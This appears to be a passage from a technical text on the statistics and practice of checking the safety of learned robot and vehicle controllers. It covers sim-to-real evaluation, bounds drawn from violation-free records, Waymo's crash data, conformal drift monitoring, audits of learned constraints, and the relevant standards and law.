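$$\hat\mu=\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N f_j}_{\text{extra simulated trials}}+\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(Y_i-f_i)}_{\text{correction from pairs}},$$

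where $Y_i$ is a real result and $f_i$ its simulated counterpart. Suppose a robot succeeds in 80 per cent of 10,000 extra simulations. In 100 paired trials, it succeeds 75 times in simulation and 60 times in reality. The correction is −15 percentage points, so the estimated real success rate is 65 per cent.

The simulations help more when the simulated and real outcomes agree in more of the individual pairs. If only 17 of the 100 pairs differ, the standard error is about 3.9 percentage points, compared with 4.9 from the real trials alone. If 25 differ, it is about 4.8, so the 10,000 simulations add almost no precision. The correction removes any constant bias in the simulator.

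Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested this approach, which they call SureSim, on a real Franka arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They measured how well one policy, trained on 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate, handled other objects. They used 60 objects in paired real and simulated trials and up to 700 more in simulation only. Adding the simulations narrowed the 90 per cent confidence interval from an average width of 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Matching that precision without simulation would have taken over a third more real trials.

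For a second policy, the benefit depended on one starting position. With objects placed at any of four positions, real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.59, and SureSim reduced the number of real trials needed by just over 20 per cent. Without the most difficult position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The simulator had captured the difference between hard and easy positions but not the smaller differences among the easy ones.

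SureSim's guarantee also assumes that the real and simulated trials sample the same range of situations. Badithela and colleagues took most of their simulated objects from a separate collection and removed those with no real counterpart, so the two ranges matched only approximately. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same statistical method to delicate manipulation tasks and builds its simulated scenes from 3D reconstructions of real ones.

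Pairing is not always possible. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) introduced a method that uses simulators without pairing, but it gives a single estimate with no interval. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) added the interval using a betting game like Dejavu's. Each simulator predicts the mean and variance of the real results. The method combines these predictions to set the next stake, runs a real trial, then gives more weight to the simulators that predicted the result well.

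Only real results change the gambler's capital, so the interval is valid however bad the simulators are, provided that the real trials are independent and their average does not change. Chen and Weng (2026) give a short proof of this in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*. A bad simulator leads to poor bets, which widen the interval.

Chen and Weng tested the method on a humanoid robot following movement commands and on recorded results from two other robots. Across these and synthetic tests, the intervals were on average 51.6 per cent narrower than those of nine other methods. This average excludes SureSim, which could be applied to only one task. The reduction was smaller with fewer real trials: 32 per cent with at most 30 trials and 10 per cent with at most 10 trials. For the recorded results, the "simulators" were artificial probability distributions, so those tests show the value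 of a good guess about the mean and variance more than that of simulating a robot's physics.

Any simulator can help this method only to a limited extent when failures are rare. Suppose engineers need to show a failure rate below 1 per cent at the 5 per cent error level. Even if a perfect simulator set every stake, a real trial without a failure could multiply the gambler's capital by at most $1/0.99$. The capital must reach 20 times its starting value, which would take at least 299 real trials in a row without a failure.

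## Evidence gathered after release

A deployed controller keeps producing evidence about how well it works. Much of this evidence is an absence of violations, which is weaker evidence than it seems when the record is short.

### How much a clean record shows

Suppose that every trial has the same probability $p$ of a violation and that the trials are independent. The chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is then $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the violation rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

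$$(1-p_{\max})^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Trials, all without a violation | Violation rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The ground robot that succeeded in all ten trials with the ORN-CBF filter could therefore have a failure rate of up to 26 per cent. The quadrotor's failure rate is similarly uncertain because it made few real flights. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 per cent takes 299 trials without a violation, as in the betting game, or 473 trials with one violation.

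The count must also start at a point chosen in advance. An engineer who restarts the count after every violation will eventually record 299 clean trials in a row, even with a controller that fails 2 per cent of the time. If the engineer changes the controller, the earlier trials no longer count, because they were run on a different system.

It is also easy to count too many trials. A building controller that acts every five minutes makes 12,960 decisions in 45 days. If each decision counts as a trial and none leads to a violation, the upper bound on the violation rate is 0.02 per cent of decisions. But one hot afternoon affects dozens of decisions in a row, so the day is a more realistic unit. After 45 days without a violation, the upper bound is 6.4 per cent of days.

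The sim-to-real gap doesn't affect a record of zero violations collected on the real system. But if the record counts only breaches of the learned limit, it provides no evidence about whether that limit is correct.

### The driving record

Driverless cars have the largest public record of any physical system of this kind, so they can show what a large volume of data can establish. The record doesn't isolate the effect of learned constraints, because a crash rate measures the combined effect of a car's sensors, maps, learned and hand-written rules, and remote human assistance.

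Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, treated each mile as a trial. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, the cars would need

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-1.09\times10^{-8})}\approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. Estimating the rate to within 20 per cent, if it matched the human rate, would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles.

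Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its fleet has nearly 4,000 vehicles, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), far more than Kalra and Paddock imagined.

Waymo's total is close to 275 million miles, but the calculation requires that distance to be driven without a death. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, an article on the news site tucson.com, found one death in federal crash reports from June 2025 to May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was hit by another driver, who fled. Kalra and Paddock's measure counts every death regardless of fault, and by the same method one death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically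 meaningful comparison of death rates.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo compares its crashes with those expected of average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. Its published reductions imply these counts:

| Crash outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
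| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

With only three crashes, chance could have affected the estimate. If the figure for human drivers is exact, the reduction in serious crashes could be from about 85 to 99 per cent, which is large even at the low end.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, independently studied crashes from an earlier period, 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, so the institute's researchers read the reports and kept only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Of the 736 crashes that happened on public roads with the automation engaged, they kept 22 per cent. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's crash rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers, over about 50 million driverless miles. The researchers couldn't calculate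 rates for other companies, which don't publish their mileage. According to the study's abstract, *Rise of the machines*, coding reports by hand is unsustainable as the number of incidents grows.

Critics quoted by Infobae say the average human driver is too easy a comparison because the human figures include old cars and distracted drivers. In their view, the result mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo points to a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. This weakens the objection, although newer cars can still have distracted drivers.

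The reduction also varied by type of crash. Waymo had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had, but only 48 per cent fewer front-to-rear crashes. *Rise of the machines* helps to explain the smaller figure. Waymo vehicles ran into the back of another vehicle at a rate 91 per cent below the human rate, but were hit from behind at a rate only 40 per cent below it.

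Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, warns that combined figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases and minor incidents. Combined figures can also hide a recent change, because Waymo pools all its software releases. If a new release had driven the last 10 million miles and been no safer than a human driver, it would probably have caused about two serious crashes. The total would rise from three to five, but the overall reduction would still be 91 per cent.

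The record therefore supports the claim that Waymo's cars caused far fewer injuries than average human driving on the surface streets where they operated. It isn't enough to establish how safe the latest release is, or how safe the cars are on freeways or in snowy cities.

### Evidence that arrives sooner

Most learned controllers will never accumulate hundreds of millions of miles of use, so engineers also look for warning signs that occur more often than harm.

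Engineers can begin by running the controller in shadow mode, without authority over the equipment, as on the 104 hotel units. They learn whether live conditions match the training data and how often its outputs differ from the existing controller's, but they can't see the effects its outputs would have had. Suppose the existing controller keeps a room at 24 °C, and the shadow controller repeatedly outputs a smaller valve opening. Each output looks harmless because the room is still at 24 °C. With authority, the shadow controller would have let the room warm up and then had to cool it.

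Tests that replay recorded actions can also miss problems. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) tested several safety filters on robot arms. One of them, UNISafe, treats a situation as unsafe when predictions from several learned models disagree. In simulations where the robot's policy responded to each new situation, UNISafe intervened so often that the arm frequently stalled. The stalling did not appear on a real arm that replayed recorded commands.

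A staged release lets the controller run a small part of the system, such as one building, or run only during hours of light load. Engineers can see the real consequences of its decisions while limiting the damage from a mistake, but only under the conditions of that stage. By the measure IIHS used, Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent below the human rate in Phoenix, where its public service began, but only 35 per cent below in San Francisco, where it expanded next. Engineers relying on the Phoenix results alone would have expected too large an advantage over human drivers in San Francisco.

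Staged release also makes it easier to withdraw a system. In May 2026, Waymo paused freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handled construction sites. According to tucson.com, federal data showed no Waymo incidents in Phoenix related to freeway construction. The local crash record alone would therefore not have revealed the problem.

Near misses, such as passing within half a metre of a person, show how often a system comes close to a violation. If a robot has 20 near misses and no collisions in 1,000 trips, the absence of collisions alone means the collision rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent. If one in 50 near misses led to a collision under an earlier controller, the estimated rate is 0.04 per cent. That ratio may not hold for a new controller, which may pass closer to people with better control or turn a larger share of near misses into collisions.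 A robot that fails to detect a person may also hit them without having had any near misses.

The number of safety filter interventions measures how often a policy proposes an action that the filter classifies as unsafe. A low count may mean that the policy is safe, or that the filter fails to detect the danger. A filter that wrongly classifies a stairwell as safe will let a delivery robot drive into it, and the log will show no intervention.

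Operator overrides can reveal errors of this kind, because the operator can recognize a staircase. Of these signals, only overrides regularly involve a person applying the real requirement instead of the learned one. However, the number of overrides also depends on the operator. Waymo's *accelerating pace of learning* (2017) reports that safety-related takeovers by its test drivers fell from 0.8 per thousand miles in 2015 to 0.2 in 2016. Better software could explain the fall, but so could easier routes or drivers who trusted the car more and waited longer before taking over.

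An override also prevents engineers from seeing what would have happened without it. Kalra and Paddock note that developers can reconstruct this afterwards. If they use a simulator to do so, the simulator's errors carry over into the evidence.

### Watching for change

A model's good record may stop applying when the system changes, as it did at the cooling plants where BCOOLER's sensors drifted. Engineers can watch for this by comparing each of the model's predictions with what the system then does.

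Conformal prediction uses past prediction errors to set a margin for the next one. For example, a program sorts the last 1,000 errors by size and sets the margin at the value that 90 per cent of them do not exceed. If conditions stay the same, the next error has about a 90 per cent chance of falling within that margin. A larger error counts as a miss.

An alarm can count the misses beyond the expected 10 per cent. If a fault raises the miss rate to 30 per cent, the excess grows by an average of 0.2 per reading, so an alarm set at 10 excess misses sounds after about 50 readings. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) describes this kind of steady growth after a sudden change. It also notes that an alarm that always counts from the same starting point can fail when conditions swing back and forth, because periods with too few misses offset periods with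 too many. It therefore looks for the largest deviation over many possible stretches of data.

The alarm level must also account for chance. In 50 independent readings with no fault, the number of misses has a standard deviation of about 2, so an excess of 10 would be very unusual. Over 10,000 such readings the standard deviation is 30, so an alarm set at an excess of 10 would often sound when there is no fault.

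Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the margin continuously as well as recording misses. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced the update

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, $\alpha_t$ is the working value that sets the margin at step $t$, $\gamma$ is the step size, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. The program sets the margin so that a share $1-\alpha_t$ of past errors fall within it.

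With a target of 0.1 and Gibbs and Candès's step size of 0.005, a miss changes the working value from 0.1 to

$$0.1+0.005\,(0.1-1)=0.0955 .$$

The next margin must therefore contain 90.45 per cent of past errors instead of 90. If the prediction had fallen within the margin, the working value would have risen to 0.1005 and the margin could have shrunk slightly. A miss moves the value nine times as far as a success, so the changes cancel out when one reading in ten is a miss.

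### What happens after a sudden shift

Suppose a controller predicts water temperature every five minutes. None of its last 1,000 errors exceeded 0.5 °C, but a fault now makes every error 1.5 °C. An ordinary conformal margin based on the latest 1,000 errors stays too small until more than 100 of them come from the faulty period, which takes 101 misses, or more than eight hours. The adaptive margin becomes large enough after 19 misses, or about an hour and a half.

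Those 19 misses lower the working value to 0.0145. Each success raises it by 0.0005, so returning to 0.1 takes 171 successes. Over the whole episode, the program misses 19 of 190 readings, exactly the 10 per cent target. However, all the misses come in a row just after the fault, when an accurate margin matters most.

Gibbs and Candès's guarantee allows this because it covers the long-run average. Whatever happens to the data, the share of misses over $T$ steps differs from the target by at most

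$$\frac{\max\{\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

In this example the limit is $181/T$. To guarantee an average within one percentage point of the target, the program would need 18,100 readings, or about two months of operation. The formula does not limit how many misses can occur together within that time.

A larger step size speeds up the response but makes the margin less stable. Gibbs and Candès tested their method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks and found that it performed well on all of them. For Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company, the fixed method failed during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive one stayed close to its target. But they measured coverage over 500 trading days at a time, so missing 20 days in a row would lower it by less than four percentage points.

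*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) measures recovery more directly, by recording how long coverage over the latest 100 readings stays below 89 per cent after a shift. The size of the margin also matters, because a very wide margin may leave a controller with no permitted action. In simulations with an abrupt change, *Online Localized Conformal Prediction* (2026) found that standard adaptive methods restored coverage mainly by widening every prediction range. A version that also accounted for which conditions were hard to predict recovered with much smaller ranges.

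### A filter that responds to its own errors

Cao and Bansal use the adaptive update to make a robot's safety filter more cautious. Like LatentCBF, their filter relies on a learned world model and a learned failure condition. At each step, it measures the distance between the model's predicted state and the state inferred from the latest camera images. These errors set the radius of a region around the next predicted state, and the filter bases its decision on the least safe state that it finds there. An upper limit on the radius keeps wildly implausible states out of the region.

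In one simulation, a car entered a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The predictions of UNISafe's learned models stayed similar until the car crashed, because the models all had the same error. Another method, ACoFi, checked whether its safety estimates were consistent with each other, but it also missed the change because the estimates all came from the same wrong model. Cao and Bansal's filter detected the sudden rise in prediction error and steered the car away from an obstacle.

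In the next test, a real Franka arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. The arm replayed 20 successful and 20 failed throws with each of four filters under each of three conditions, for a total of 480 runs. All four filters prevented many failures in familiar conditions. When the camera images reached the filters ten steps late, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the other three.

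In these experiments, the target miss rate was 0.2 and the step size was 0.05. At 15 decisions per second, five misses in a row take a third of a second and expand the region to its upper limit. The formal guarantee is much weaker than the results. For a ten-second run with these settings, it gives at least a 75 per cent probability that the error exceeds the radius in no more than 56 per cent of steps. Cao and Bansal say the method reacts to errors after they occur and doesn't formally guarantee safety.

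The method corrects for errors in predicted motion but not in the learned failure condition. If people had labelled a cracked vase as a success, even a perfect prediction of the crack would not trigger the filter.

### Checking the constraint itself

Finding constraint error requires comparing the learned rule with the real requirement. Suppose a warehouse robot has learned how fast it may pass people. Safety staff could watch recordings of proposed actions and judge whether each is acceptable, without knowing how the rule classified it, since that might influence them.

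A random sample would consist mostly of easy cases, so the auditors should take extra cases from near the rule's boundary. They should also include actions proposed by the current controller. An optimiser tends to choose actions close to a limit, as happened with the learned grid limits, so old records may contain too few such actions.

An audit of one month might produce these results:

| Rule's verdict | Actions in the month | Actions judged | Verdicts found wrong | Estimated errors |
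|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted, far from the boundary | 9,000 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Permitted, near the boundary | 1,000 | 100 | 12 | 120 |
| Forbidden, near the boundary | 500 | 100 | 30 | 150 |

The rule wrongly permits an estimated 120 actions and wrongly forbids an estimated 150. The first row shows zero errors, but it is based on only 50 verdicts. By the formula for clean records, the error rate could still be up to 5.8 per cent, which would mean more than 500 wrongly permitted actions. The auditors should therefore judge more of the easy cases as well.

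Whether to tighten the rule depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If wrongly permitting an action is 20 times as harmful as wrongly forbidding one, the 120 wrongly permitted and 150 wrongly forbidden actions near the boundary have a total harm of 120 × 20 + 150 = 2,550. A stricter rule might forbid another 500 actions, of which 90 are unacceptable and 410 are acceptable. This would leave 30 wrongly permitted and 560 wrongly forbidden, and reduce the total harm to 30 × 20 + 560 = 1,160. Auditors who counted only errors would have preferred the original rule, which makes 270 errors rather than 590.

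Accident logs cannot replace this comparison. They may reveal actions that the rule wrongly permitted, but a forbidden action never takes place, so it has no outcome to log. To find out whether the rule is too strict, people have to judge the forbidden actions or try some of them under supervision.

Judges can also be wrong or disagree. If two judges often give different answers for the same recording, some of the estimated 12 per cent error rate may come from their inconsistency. Their disagreement may also mean that the requirement is unclear, in which case the managers need to clarify it before anyone adjusts the rule.

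### Safety cases, standards and the law

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Waymo says it assesses each new combination of software and hardware against acceptance criteria before release, then uses its crash record to check that this process works. A safety case for a learned constraint must include evidence that the controller obeys the constraint and separate evidence that the constraint matches the real requirement.

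UL 4600, an American standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, requires developers to make a safety case but doesn't prescribe a design or set a maximum crash rate. Developers must also choose measurements that would show, once the product is in service, if part of that case was wrong. They could use the audit above for this, but the standard doesn't treat learned constraints as a separate category.

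ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in safety-related functions of road vehicles, including safety requirements, training data, testing and monitoring in operation. It best suits given constraints, because engineers first set the safety requirements and then show that the AI component meets them. It has no separate procedure for a requirement that an algorithm has estimated.

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of systems it classifies as high-risk. These systems can include AI used as a safety component in running road traffic or supplying electricity, gas, heating or water, so a learned security limit for a power grid could qualify. Providers must manage risks, use relevant and sufficiently representative data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and monitor the system after release. They must also test it against measures and thresholds defined in advance. The Act doesn't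 mention learned constraints or explain how to check a threshold that was itself learned.

Under amendments that took effect in July 2026, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including those in electricity supply. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products covered by EU safety legislation.
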